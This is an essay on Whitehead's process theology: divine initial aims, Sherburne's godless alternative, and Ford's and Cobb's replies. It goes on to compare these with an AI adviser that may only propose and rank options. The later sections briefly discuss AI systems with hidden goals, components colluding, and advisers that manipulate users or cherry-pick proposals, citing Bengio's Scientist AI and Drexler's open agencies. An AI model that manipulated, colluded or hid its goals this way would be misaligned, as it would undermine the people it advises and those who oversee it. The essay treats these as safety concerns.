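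It is less clear whether God decides the values or only knows them. Cobb's remark that God knows which act would bring about the most value suggests that God only knows them, much as a doctor can rank treatments by how well they work without making them work. But in his 1970 exchange with Neville, Ford says that God's primordial decision creates what goodness is. Neville's charge of arbitrariness is much stronger against Ford's version, but it has some force against Cobb's too, because beauty has several components and someone has to decide how to trade them off.

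In *Lewis S. Ford's Theology* (1998), Neville suggests that people can recognize value in future possibilities without God giving them an initial aim. On this view, the sincere question could attract Ruth because she sees that it is good, without God first giving that moment of her life a desire for it.

God's power over attraction is the most important of the three for Neville's argument, and Whitehead says least about its limits. The moment can revalue the desire it takes from God, but Whitehead sets no upper limit on that desire's initial strength. If God could increase this strength indefinitely, Ruth's moment could keep its power of self-causation and still almost never depart from the aim. Felt proposes that God is free to care more or less intensely about an occasion. That freedom might give God this power, if the occasion's desire grew with God's.

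Occasions often seem to fall short of the best option, so God either can't make that option more attractive or chooses not to. If God chooses not to, process theologians must explain why God holds back when doing so allows so much suffering, which is the same question they ask other theists. To avoid that question, they have to say that God already makes the best option as attractive as possible and that this often isn't enough.

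## Must the aims come from a single source?

If God already makes the best option as attractive as possible and Ruth still snaps, her habits must have a strong pull of their own. Perhaps they could also supply her aim, without God. Some of Whitehead's followers think so and keep the rest of his system.

Whitehead writes that without God "there could be nothing new in the world, and no order in the world" (p. 247, reproduced in the *Contextual Index*). He expected incompatible tendencies to gradually eliminate all balance and intensity, leaving "a dead level of ineffectiveness".

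This combines two arguments. The first is about novelty and rests on the ontological principle, since some actual entity has to make new possibilities relevant. Whitehead adds on page 31 that relevance requires "agency of comparison", so something must already have compared the sincere question with the other replies.

The second argument is about order. Ruth's present moment and her colleague's are contemporaries, which in Whitehead's system cannot feel each other, so neither can adjust to what the other is becoming. She may soften just as he presses the attack if each moment aims only at what its own past suggests, whereas aims that both come from God can at least be compatible. This is a better argument for a single source than the need for novelty, which several uncoordinated sources could meet. But a shared past also coordinates people to some extent, as when two colleagues have sat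 through the same kind of meeting for years.

### Sherburne's dominant occasion

In *Whitehead without God*, Donald Sherburne (1967) identifies three roles for God in Whitehead's system: preserving the past, providing a place for eternal objects, and supplying aims. He argues that the first role makes the system incoherent and that the world can fill all three without God.

Sherburne's argument about the past starts from William Christian's reading of Whitehead. A finished occasion is no longer actual, so something actual has to keep it available for later occasions to feel, and Christian says God does this. Sherburne asks how God came to feel the occasion. While the occasion was happening, it was God's contemporary, and contemporaries cannot feel each other. Once it was over, it was no longer actual, so God faces the same difficulty as any other entity. Exempting God from the rules would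 solve the problem, but Whitehead said God must not be an exception to them.

Sherburne's own solution is that an occasion directly feels only its immediate neighbours, which are still actual as it begins. It feels anything older indirectly, through the occasions in between. He quotes Whitehead's phrase "the continued life of the immediate past within the immediacy of the present" from *Adventures of Ideas*. If he is right, this greatly weakens the Whitehead Encyclopedia's objection that the preceding occasion has no living aim to pass on.

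He explains where the eternal objects exist by returning to a 1925 doctrine that every eternal object is by nature related to all the others. On this doctrine, an occasion that realizes one eternal object also brings in all the rest, and there is always such an occasion because the world has no first moment.

To explain the aims, Sherburne proposes that each new occasion has one *dominant* occasion in its immediate past, and that its feeling of this occasion is its subjective aim. For Ruth, the dominant occasion is presumably her own previous moment, when she was already inclined to retort. Other neighbouring occasions are *obliquely influential*. They may be the last in routes of occasions that run through the whole body, and they bring in sights, sounds, hunger pangs and memories. In an electron, they offer no significant alternative, so the electron repeats its past. A human brain has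 a great many of them, and the new occasion can combine what they bring in ways that change the aim. Ruth's might combine the colleague's half-smile with a memory of a teacher who answered rudeness with questions.

Sherburne thinks the past also provides the prior standard that value requires, since earlier occasions had frustrations and enthusiasms of their own.

### Ford's reply

Ford (1977), in *An Appraisal of Whiteheadian Nontheism*, agrees with Sherburne that the past can affect the present without God's help. He thinks the past persists as long as it has effects, so the puzzle about how God feels it never arises. He would accept that Whitehead's philosophy could work without God if there were a satisfactory account of aims without God. But he points out that Sherburne discusses aims only on the last page of his essay.

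Ford's central objection is that creativity supplies "the drive but not the focus". Creativity on its own is blind activity, and nothing in it would make an occasion's many feelings converge. He then considers where a focus might come from.

One candidate source is Sherburne's dominant occasion, but it is unclear what makes an occasion dominant. It might be the one that was in exactly the same place a moment earlier. But a passenger sitting still on a train stays in the same place relative to the carriage and not relative to the track, and under special relativity neither description has priority. The dominant occasion might instead be the previous member of the same chain, as with Ruth's successive moments. Every occasion would then have to belong to an everlasting chain. There would be no empty space, since Whitehead's empty space consists of occasions that belong to no such chain, and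 Ford thinks motion would become very hard to explain. Ford adds that on either account the dominant occasion passes on only what was already there.

Ford argues that if all past occasions shaped the aim together, each in proportion to its influence, the aim's unity would be an accident and its novelty only a rearrangement of old material. If the simplest occasions had no aims, nothing would explain how a feeling for new possibilities began. If each occasion produced its own pattern spontaneously, the pattern would come from nothing.

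The point about relativity seems the weakest, because it works only if location decides which occasion is dominant. Sherburne could say that the strongest feeling decides instead. Whitehead writes on page 245 that past feelings arrive with "their own intensive strength", and this strength doesn't require a privileged frame of reference.

Ford would then ask why the strongest feeling should unify the rest. In *Decentering Whitehead*, Sherburne (1986) later answered that every occasion has by nature an "aesthetic impulse toward order, meaning, and value". God's standard, intensity of experience, is as general as this impulse. If God can apply that standard to a specific past and get a specific ranking, an occasion might use its impulse in the same way to get a rougher one, which might be enough for Ruth's moment to choose between a question and a retort. So the focus Ford asks for may not need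 a separate source.

The past may also contribute more creativity to a present occasion than Ford allows. He holds that the occasion makes itself out of its causes and that the past gives it no creativity. Frankenberry (1983), in *The Power of the Past*, considers this interpretation extreme and maintains that Whitehead's texts give equal weight to the power of the past.

Ford's argument about novelty is stronger. An occasion cannot rank a possibility it has no access to. Sherburne can explain much novelty as recombination, since a sincere question in reply to an insult is a new combination of old things, and so is much of what people invent. He could also bring back the category of reversion, which Whitehead abolished, and let the inherited aim guide each moment toward neighbouring possibilities. But recombination doesn't explain a simple quality that nothing in the world has yet had.

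The doctrine of 1925 doesn't explain it either. In Sherburne's own example, turquoise is related to four-sided figures in the same way as pea green is. Ford infers that an eternal object is tied only to the general type of the others, not to their individual characters. So a world that contained some colours would guarantee a place for colour in general, but not for a particular shade that had never occurred. This is a good argument against anyone who, like Sherburne, accepts Whitehead's premise that unrealized forms must be somewhere. A nominalist would reject that premise.

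Ford's demand for complete explanation is less persuasive. In his 1970 defence of Whitehead's God, he held that God's primordial act creates the metaphysical principles and could have created different ones. That act has no prior reason, so Ford's theory also leaves something unexplained.

The later debate has mostly been about novelty. The philosopher George Allan (2010), in *In Defense of Secularizing Whitehead*, argues that physical purposes and "aesthetic determination" can account for it without God. Ford, in *Allan's Atheism* (2010), calls this the strongest case yet for a Whiteheadian atheism, but thinks it fails to explain genuine novelty. The two camps were still divided in 2016, when Cobb's *Whitehead, God, and a Contemporary Rift Among Whiteheadians* discussed whether they could be reconciled.

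### Cobb's many aims

Long before that, Cobb had proposed a middle position, amending the account so that past occasions contribute aims alongside God. Hybrid feelings allow this because their object need not be God.

His examples come from ordinary life. People influence their own bodies when they raise a hand or swallow food, and the body nearly always responds. They influence their future selves, less reliably, when they decide to remember an appointment or resist a temptation. They also try to influence other people, with much less success.

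Suppose Ruth resolved at breakfast to keep her temper in the meeting six hours later. At six hundred occasions a minute, more than two hundred thousand occasions separate the resolution from the insult, so it is perhaps surprising that such resolutions ever work. On Cobb's account, a resolution works the way God's aim does, when the later moment comes partly to share the earlier moment's desire.

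Sherburne's rule about neighbours could help explain why other people are harder to influence. Ruth's wish that the colleague would calm down can reach him only through her voice and face, the air, and his eyes and ears. He has to guess what she wants from what he hears and sees. In *Whitehead without God*, Sherburne observes that people misread one another's feelings alarmingly often, which would be odd if they felt those feelings directly.

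Cobb's account implies that an aim someone holds for Ruth need not be good for her. The colleague may want her to crumble in front of the meeting. If his desire reaches her moment as an aim, she will to some degree begin to share it, which plausibly describes how contempt works on people. Cobb says that God, by contrast, aims at universal satisfaction. This is a reason to give God's aim more weight than the colleague's, apart from how strongly it pulls.

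For Cobb, God's aim is "by far the most important", and God alone probably fixes the new occasion's standpoint. The occasion combines and adapts the various aims, and is finally responsible for the result. But the initial aim was supposed to guide the combining of feelings. If that aim is itself a combination, something else has to guide how it is formed, which could lead to a regress. Cobb says that God is in some respects prior to the other sources, and the easiest way to avoid the regress is to let God's aim guide the combining while the others modify it. God is then more than the largest contributor, which brings Cobb closer to Whitehead than his talk of many aims suggests.

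### If God erred or fell silent

Whitehead, Sherburne and Cobb all allow Ruth's moment to weigh one influence against another. For Whitehead, it can weigh its inherited anger against God's aim, but its first standard for judging between them came with that aim. For Sherburne, it can weigh the half-smile or a memory against the urge to retort, although twenty years of sarcasm may have shaped the standard it uses. Cobb comes closer to giving it a second opinion, because the breakfast resolution was already an aim for a moment like this one.

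A second opinion helps more if it is independent. The moment at breakfast also began with an aim from God, so if God consistently gave intensity too much weight relative to harmony, the resolution and every other aim Ruth inherits might contain the same mistake. These inherited aims could correct a single bad aim, but not a lasting bias. Sherburne's sources have no common author, so their errors needn't all be the same, though people brought up together may share many of them.

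Process theologians would not expect God to err. On Ford's 1970 view, God could not err, because God decides what goodness is. If God knows what is good but does not decide it, the idea of a mistake at least makes sense.

If God stopped supplying aims, the consequences in Whitehead's system would be worse than page 247 suggests. That passage describes a world that continues but becomes flat. But no occasion can begin without an aim, so if every aim starts with God, nothing further would happen. Cobb's world would also stop, because no one would fix the standpoints. If the standpoints could be fixed without God, Ruth could still keep her temper because she had resolved to, and people could live for a long time on inherited aims. But no possibility new to the world could enter it, because the abolition of reversion left God as the only source of new possibilities. Nothing would change in Sherburne's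 system, which doesn't include God as a source.

Sherburne thinks the world already looks like that. His example in the 1986 essay is a woman window-shopping beside the Empire State Building as a grand piano slides off the roof. God can't make the piano swerve, because the piano's occasions are too simple to do anything but continue. He argues that God's aim wouldn't warn the woman either. If aims carried facts that people lacked, pedestrians would regularly step out of the way of falling objects, and drivers would stop before unguarded crossings when trains were coming. They don't, and it would be ridiculous to say they all receive the warning and ignore it.

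Even if aims carry only possibilities, experience can teach those too. A New Yorker has learned from experience that a cab may run a red light, and a farm boy new to the city has to learn it the same way. Sherburne makes the same point about ideals. People who doubt that Shakespeare wrote the plays say he lacked the schooling, and his defenders answer that he had more than the doubters think. Both sides assume that such work requires education and experience, and neither expects God to make up for a lack of them.

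Sherburne also mentions that an aim might carry God's valuation of the possibilities, but he doesn't test this case separately. It matters most for Whitehead, whose God ranks options and need not give reasons. God could rank stepping back above walking on without telling the woman about the piano, and she would feel only an unexplained inclination to stop. But if God's rankings took account of everything already falling, such inclinations should save a noticeable number of people. A process theologian can reply that the inclination is real but usually too faint to overcome a distraction such as a shop window. That reply is consistent with the accidents, but it means we can't tell from them whether God ranked the woman's options at all.

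## What would an AI adviser built on this pattern do?

A passer-by could have warned Sherburne's window-shopper by shouting that a piano was falling. An AI adviser would also use words, but its designers could borrow one feature from Whitehead's God by having the adviser propose and rank a person's options while leaving the person to choose and act.

A tenth of a second leaves no time for advice, so suppose that Ruth gets through the meeting, and that evening the colleague emails her a list of complaints about her report, with a copy to the chair. She describes all this to an AI adviser and asks how to reply. The adviser works in five steps:

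1. It takes in her situation, including the email, the report, what she remembers of the meeting and what she says she wants.
2. It proposes several replies, such as a question about which complaint matters most, no reply at all, or a point-by-point rebuttal.
3. It ranks them.
4. It gives its reasons for the order, with the facts and guesses behind them.
5. It leaves the rest to Ruth, who can take the first option, the last one or none, and who sends any email herself.

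Under the fifth step, the adviser can't command Ruth, write to the chair behind her back, or threaten to stop helping unless she does as it recommends. *Ranking-only influence* is influence that works only by proposing and ordering options. An *advisory superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than people that affects decisions only through the advice it gives them. Ruth's case is easier to follow than a finance ministry's, though her email hardly needs such a capable adviser.

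### Matching the parts

In *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence*, the Whiteheadian philosopher Matthew Segall discusses what AI can and can't do for people. He mentions initial aims but does not compare them with a machine's advice, so the comparison in this table comes from this report, not from him.

| Part | Initial aim | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The settled past, which the occasion feels | What Ruth tells the system or lets it read |
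| Options | Possibilities that God's ordering makes relevant | Replies that the system generates |
| Ranking | God's valuation, by intensity of experience | A standard from training and instructions, perhaps adjusted to Ruth's wishes |
| Reasons | None | In words, which Ruth can question |
| Delivery | A desire with which the occasion begins | Text on a screen |
| Choice | The occasion completes itself | Ruth decides, over minutes or days |
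| Action | God cannot act in the occasion's place | The system often could act, but its designers prevent it |

God and an AI adviser are most alike in how they rank possibilities. Cobb's eternal ordering works like a fixed function. A trained model almost literally is one, because its internal settings usually stay the same after training, and its output varies only with the input and some randomness in word selection. Brown meant his comparison of God to a computer as a complaint, but it would accurately describe an AI adviser.

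An option on Ruth's screen is also a proposition in Whitehead's sense. Its subject is Ruth, and its predicate is asking which complaint matters most.

The adviser has less power over options than God has. If God's ordering gave Ruth's moment no access to some new possibility, the moment could not realize it, whereas Ruth can still telephone the colleague if the adviser leaves that option out, provided she thinks of it. However, an option people overlook may be nearly as unavailable to them as an impossible one.

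The Center for Christogenesis' *A Whiteheadian Response* describes creatures as receiving all possibilities, good and bad, along with God's call toward the better. An adviser built on this pattern would list the rebuttal Ruth is eager to send, but rate it low. This seems better than leaving it out, because she will think of it anyway and may want to know what is wrong with it. Designers would still exclude some options, such as poisoning the colleague, much as God, in Cobb's account, limits the possibilities to protect a minimum of order.

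The row on action omits a large difference between God and an AI adviser. Process theologians usually hold that God *cannot* act in an occasion's place, but an AI adviser could send Ruth's email as soon as someone connected it to her account. Its designers chose to restrain it, and they or Ruth could reverse that choice.

In Whitehead's system, the adviser would be part of the past that Ruth has to deal with, and would not occupy God's position. Its words would reach her through a screen and her eyes, as the colleague's contempt did, and each moment of her reading would still begin with an aim from God.

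Segall doubts that a machine can do the ranking properly. He describes a large language model as an aggregate, like a stone, with no dominant occasion and with electronic occasions that mostly pass on what they receive. He also relies on Whitehead's distinction between statistical probability, which is based on how often similar cases turned out a certain way, and a non-statistical kind, which is a judgment of how relevant a possibility is to a situation with no similar cases. Segall thinks no statistical measure of the past can provide that judgment. He concludes that AI may be the ultimate means but "cannot supply us with our ends".

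Even if Segall is right about consciousness, that need not affect the advice. The adviser only has to offer Ruth a relevant question, because her own moments can feel its relevance. A system can also combine features of many old cases into a reply that suits a new one, which is how Sherburne explained much human novelty. Segall's remark about ends is more troublesome, because a ranking needs a standard. If Ruth doesn't care whether her report is any good, a well-argued list of emails won't by itself make her care. But a machine that can't supply ends may still affect them. An adviser that always explained its rankings by the effect on her reputation might gradually teach Ruth to judge her replies that way.

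### Oracles, open agencies and Scientist AI

AI researchers separated advice from action for their own reasons, mainly worry about what a very capable system might do if it could act freely.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible AIs partly by how much they would do on their own. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, an *oracle* only answers questions, a *genie* carries out a command and waits for the next, and a *sovereign* pursues its objectives autonomously. An oracle could tell Ruth how the colleague would probably take a question. A genie would patch up the quarrel when she told it to, and a sovereign might run her whole department. Bostrom thought that an oracle could be useful even if its goals differed from its users', and that people could misuse one that worked as intended. For example, the colleague could ask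 an oracle how to humiliate Ruth.

Ruth wants a recommendation as well as a forecast, which requires more of a system. *Oracle AI*, an older taxonomy, reserves the word "Advisor" for a system that works out what people ought to do, and rates it as hard to build as an AI with a full specification of human values. That rating seems too high for advice on an email, since a rough idea of what Ruth wants is enough to rank three replies, and she can correct the ranking. It is more plausible for advice on reorganizing a country's economy, where few people could tell that the ranking was wrong.

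The guide to Bostrom's book also reprints an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. He argued that people imagine a question-answerer without goals because they overlook how much goal-seeking it takes to answer a question. A very capable system has to plan how to gather knowledge and pick good answers from an enormous number of possible ones, which already makes it a powerful optimizer. This is a good point about thinking, but it matters what the system optimizes. Searching for the most accurate forecast of the colleague's reaction is much less worrying than searching for the words that will get Ruth to send a particular email.

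Some proposals divide the work among several systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to treating superintelligence as the mind of a single rational agent, a model that theorists borrowed from idealized human decision makers. In a later essay on "open agencies", he describes generative models that produce many plans, most of which people discard, critics that help select among them, and other systems that carry out limited tasks on a schedule and a budget. He adds that these roles differ in task rather than ability, so very capable models could fill all of them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he leaves the choice among plans to humans, while AI systems point out problems and clarify trade-offs.

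Whitehead's God both proposes and ranks possibilities. Under Drexler's plan, one system might suggest the question and another might argue against it, and Ruth would read both. This is closer to Cobb's many aims than to Whitehead, and it has a similar weakness, because sources with a common origin can share a mistake. Drexler relies on opposed roles, diverse training and restricted communication to stop the components from colluding. Restricted communication doesn't address an innocent error that every component learned from the same texts, so preventing such errors depends mostly on diverse training. His scheme also goes beyond ranking-only influence, since AI systems carry out the plans people choose.

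The most fully specified of these proposals is Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues presented it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argued that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and affordances (ways of acting on the world). Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals and few affordances.

Its core is a Predictor, which *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. Given a context x and a statement y that is either true or false, the Predictor returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true in that context. Training pushes these estimates toward the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that a reasoner with particular starting beliefs should assign after considering all the data. For Ruth, x might be the quarrel so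 far and the fact that she sends the question, and y might be "the colleague answers civilly". Replacing the question in x with silence, and then with the rebuttal, would give her three probabilities to compare.

To keep the Predictor from just repeating what people say, its designers would record most texts as claims that someone made. The data would record that a certain author wrote "apologies always work", and the Predictor would separately estimate whether they do. The training would also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it would not reward the Predictor for what happens after people read its predictions. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings, which they think favours answers that steer people. If users gave high marks to an adviser that approved of their rebuttals, more training on those marks would move rebuttals up the list.

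Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor *disinterested* because it has no stake in what its predictions bring about. It is nearly the opposite of Whitehead's God, who on Cobb's account feels the best possibility with a desire that it come true. By Bengio and colleagues' standard, a proposer should not have such a desire.

They also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor anyway:

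chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

If all the Predictors that training could start from are sorted by their distance from the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous ones at any distance, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand (invented numbers), the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of danger, which random errors almost never produce. They expect C to be small because training contains no signal that rewards harm or any other effect on the world.

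The argument depends on both numbers being small, for which they offer plausibility arguments. They argue that even if training accidentally produced a system with hidden goals, it would still have to misjudge danger in a coordinated way, which would usually show up as poor performance or an odd explanation. The bound covers only hidden goals, not honest mistakes about the colleague's temper, misuse, or the systems that people might build around the Predictor.

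Three probabilities don't by themselves rank Ruth's options. If silence is most likely to keep the peace and the question is most likely to improve the report, the ranking depends on which outcome matters more. Bengio and colleagues would have the data treat "Red is the best color" as something a person said, and they don't promise convergence on moral truth. So the values behind Ruth's ranking would have to come from outside the Predictor, either from her or from the program around it, which they call the Scaffold. The Scaffold can also block an answer if the Predictor's estimate of the harm from releasing it is too high.

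Advice can also change what it predicts. If the adviser tells Ruth that the question will probably go well, she may write it warmly, and it will go well. If it tells her the opposite, she may write it stiffly and fail. Either forecast could come true because she read it. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues let the Scaffold choose between the forecasts by explicit criteria that people can audit. This is sensible, but it means that even a system with no preferences of its own must rely on someone else's to decide which forecast to give.

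More recently, *AI Safety* (2026) proposes using Scientist AI to supervise other systems. For example, if an AI agent suggested installing a software patch, the Predictor would forecast the consequences, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Ruth's adviser would influence her, and AI researchers distinguish several kinds of influence. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines them for AI agents that influence one another, but the definitions also apply to people. In *persuasion*, the target takes information, arguments or framings into its own reasoning and comes to prefer the action the persuader wants. *Deception* introduces false premises. *Coercion* changes the target's incentives by threatening and imposing penalties.

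Smith and colleagues don't define *manipulation* separately, and they count social pressure as a technique of persuasion, though many people would call it manipulative. Anthropic sets a narrower standard in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave. Anthropic tells Claude not to influence people in ways that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass their rational agency. By this standard, influence can be manipulative even if it doesn't involve a lie. As a rough test, Anthropic says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to it.

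OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI announced an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it wrote that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

An adviser that ranks replies and honestly explains the order can satisfy rules like these. It's less clear that an initial aim could. The aim involves no falsehood or threat, but it isn't persuasion in Smith and colleagues' sense either, because no reasoning has begun in the occasion that an argument could influence. Ruth's moment begins with the desire to ask the question. If an AI gave Ruth a desire that she hadn't thought about and didn't notice receiving, it would break Anthropic's rule and probably fail the disclosure test too.

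Whitehead could answer that God bypasses nobody's judgment, since nobody exists to judge until the aim arrives. An AI company can't give this answer, because Ruth existed long before her adviser did. She has her own habits, friends and opinion of the report, and she can test the adviser's advice against them. This is the main reason ranking leaves her freer than it leaves one of her moments.

But the difference may shrink with use. After ten years of daily advice, some of the preferences Ruth uses to judge the adviser would have come from it. A child who had grown up with an adviser would be even closer to the position of Whitehead's occasion, which gets its first standard of value from the same source as its options.

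### Whose values set the ranking?

On Ford's 1970 view, God's ranking is good by definition. An AI's standard comes from training data and from instructions that people wrote. That standard can go wrong because the system misunderstands Ruth, or it can work exactly as its owner intended, at her expense.

If Ruth's employer supplies the adviser and wants fewer disputes to reach management, the adviser might put silence first for reasons that have little to do with her. OpenAI's rule against steering with an agenda counts against this design. But under the same version of the Model Spec, a developer's instructions take priority over a user's, and developers can override most of the guidelines within limits that OpenAI sets.

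It seems natural to let Ruth set the standard for a personal adviser by telling it how much she minds a quarrel compared with a weak report. That would settle some of the trade-offs that Whitehead left to God. But her wishes may change between midnight and the next morning, and the colleague has interests too. An adviser that served only Ruth might give a high rank to a rebuttal that wrecked the colleague's career over a few tactless remarks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) argues that assistants must respond to the competing claims of users, developers and society, on principles reached through fair public deliberation. Cobb's God has no such divided loyalty, since God aims at everyone's satisfaction.

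*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) divides the choice of an AI's values into three tasks: identifying the reasons relevant to a case, measuring their strength, and combining them into a verdict. Either experts or everyone the AI affects could do this. Reasonable people disagree about how strong the reasons are, and even about whether a correct answer exists, so nobody can defend a set of values just by showing that it is right. Advocates of democratic methods hope that giving everyone a fair say can justify the values politically when no one can prove them correct.

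One argument that the public would also choose *better* values uses Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, if voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be correct as the electorate grows. Steingrüber and Baum reply that real voters rarely meet these conditions, and that the theorem could also apply to a large panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is part of what people dispute.

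They find it more promising to argue that values chosen by experts could illegitimately coerce an AI's users, if an AI's values can coerce anyone at all. This argument is hard to apply to an adviser that only ranks, because a ranking by itself imposes no penalty on Ruth. They are less hopeful about the complaint that experts would gain illegitimate *authority*, but that complaint seems to fit an adviser better, because a list from a system that is nearly always right carries authority even when everyone is free to ignore it.

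Steingrüber and Baum lean toward mixed arrangements, such as having the public supply the reasons and experts add any that are missing. Currently, developers mostly write the rules. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) speaks as an Anthropic employee who helped write Claude's constitution. Anthropic reports that many people inside and outside the company and several Claude models contributed to the document, so earlier models had some part in setting the standard for later ones.

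### Inspecting, comparing and switching off

Ruth can't examine an initial aim, but she can ask an adviser why it put the question first. She can also change one detail of her story and see whether the order changes.

The reasons the adviser gives might not be the ones that produced its ranking. Bengio and colleagues try to link the two. In their design, the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as "the colleague already regrets the insult", and the Predictor assigns each one a probability that helps determine the answer. An explanation that looked good but did not support the answer would then lower the system's accuracy in training. They admit that this covers only what the system can put into words.

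Even sincere reasons can leave out what matters. *Superintelligence 15* discusses an AI that describes its plans before carrying them out. The AI has to summarize, and if it is wrong about someone's values without knowing where, it won't know which details to mention. The adviser might correctly predict that a point-by-point rebuttal would expose an error by the trainee who prepared Ruth's tables, but leave that out because it doesn't know Ruth would mind.

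Ruth can also put the same facts to an adviser from another company. This works fairly well for catching an owner's bias, since two owners seldom want the same thing from her. It works less well for catching a mistake that both systems learned from similar data. *How to make the future better* proposes giving citizens wide access to superintelligent advisers so they can learn how to keep power democratically distributed. If all citizens used the same adviser, its owner would hold much of the power they were trying to spread.

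Finally, Ruth can switch the adviser off. Whitehead's world would stop without God's aims, but without the adviser Ruth would still have the colleague's email and some idea of what she wanted to say. A ministry that had let its own experts go would find it much harder to do without one.

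## How much can an adviser achieve who may only propose and rank?

Economists and political scientists have long studied people who can make proposals but can't impose them. Their models allow fairly exact answers about what such people can get.

### The power to write the proposal

Suppose a school superintendent wants the largest budget he can get. The voters must approve it, but he alone decides which figure they vote on. If they reject it, the budget reverts to a level set by law. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed votes of this kind and called the proposer the *agenda setter*.

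Suppose a single voter decides on a budget. Her ideal is $4 million, and she likes a budget less the further it is from that amount. The fallback is $0.

1. The fallback is 4 away from the voter's ideal.
2. She therefore accepts any figure that is no more than 4 away, which means anything up to 8. At exactly 8 she is indifferent, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes.
3. So the superintendent proposes 8.

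The voter gets twice the budget she wanted and is no better off than with no budget at all. Her right to refuse guarantees only that she won't do worse than the fallback.

If the fallback is some other figure q below 4, the highest budget she will accept is 8 − q. Romer and Rosenthal point out an odd consequence of this. If the law let the superintendent levy 3 without asking anyone, the voter would compare his proposal with 3 instead of 0, and would accept at most 5. Giving him some power to command would reduce the budget he gets from 8 to 5, and the voter would be much happier. So taking away an adviser's power to command doesn't always reduce the adviser's influence.

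They proposed to test the model in Oregon, where each school district could levy, without a vote, an amount that depended on what it had spent in 1916. If voters got the budgets they wanted, the 1916 figure would make no difference. If superintendents or school boards controlled the agenda, districts with a low 1916 figure should now spend more, other things being equal.

The fallback for someone with an AI adviser is whatever they could do without it. Ruth's fallback is good because she can write her own email. A ministry that has let its experts go has a much worse fallback, so it would accept worse proposals from the same adviser than it would have before. The adviser's owner therefore gains from the ministry's dependence even if the adviser never encourages it.

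A rival proposer can change the result. If another candidate for superintendent offers 7, the voter prefers that to 8, and a candidate who offers 6 beats them both. 4 is the only offer a rival can't beat. This depends on the candidates wanting to win, because two superintendents who cared only about the size of the budget could both offer 8. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether limited competition for the setter's position would bring the budget all the way down to 4.

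Letting the voter choose freely has the same effect, since she can write in 4. Letting her choose from the superintendent's own list may not help at all, because he can offer 8 and 12, and she will take 8. An AI adviser that lists several options therefore gives up an agenda setter's power only if the list includes the good ones, or if the user can think of them unaided. Ruth probably can, but the ministry may have bought the adviser because it can't.

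### Leading a group step by step

The superintendent also can't gradually lead a single voter who knows what she wants to something worse than the original fallback. However many proposals he makes, each one she accepts must be at least as good for her as the last one she accepted.

A group doesn't have this protection. Suppose three legislators have 10 million dollars each for their districts, and a committee chair who controls the agenda has nothing. The chair makes three proposals in turn:

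| Proposal | First legislator | Second legislator | Third legislator | Chair | Who gains and votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | |
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 8 | First and second |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 17 | First and third |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 27 | Second and third |

A majority gains at every step, and the chair ends up with 27 of the 30 million. One would expect legislators who saw this coming to refuse the first proposal. But Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, prove that foresight doesn't save them. In a broad class of problems that includes dividing money, a setter who can keep making proposals gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point. (An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which nobody would gain by changing only their own.)

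An adviser to a cabinet or a parliament could be in the chair's position if it made all the proposals and could revise them after each vote. The members would be safer if they could also make proposals.

### When the voter can't judge the proposal

The voter in Romer and Rosenthal's model knows what each budget would be worth to her. People would consult an AI far more capable than themselves largely because they don't know what their options would be worth to them. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies what happens when people choose without that knowledge.

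In their main example, a proposer privately sees several workable policies and puts one forward. Each policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the responder, who must approve it. If she refuses, both get 0. The value of x varies randomly between policies and averages 1, so a policy picked at random would be worth 1 to each of them on average. A policy with x above 2 harms her.

Suppose she can't evaluate the proposal at all. The proposer will then put forward the policy with the largest x. Under the paper's distribution, the largest of K numbers is on average 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. For three policies this is about 1.83, so she still gains a little on average by accepting. For four it is about 2.08, and she should expect to lose. She would do better to refuse any proposal from someone who had four or more policies to choose from, even though most of those policies would have been good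 for her.

The result is less extreme if she can sometimes evaluate proposals. With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that she can judge a proposal, the proposer offers something good for both in about 84% of cases. When she can't judge, she accepts only about 17% of the time, so 34% of all proposals pass. If she were more trusting, the proposer would cherry-pick more often, and her trust would be a mistake. Choosing a policy at random would be better for both, raising the proposer's average gain from 0.58 to 0.90 and hers from 0.10 to 1.03.

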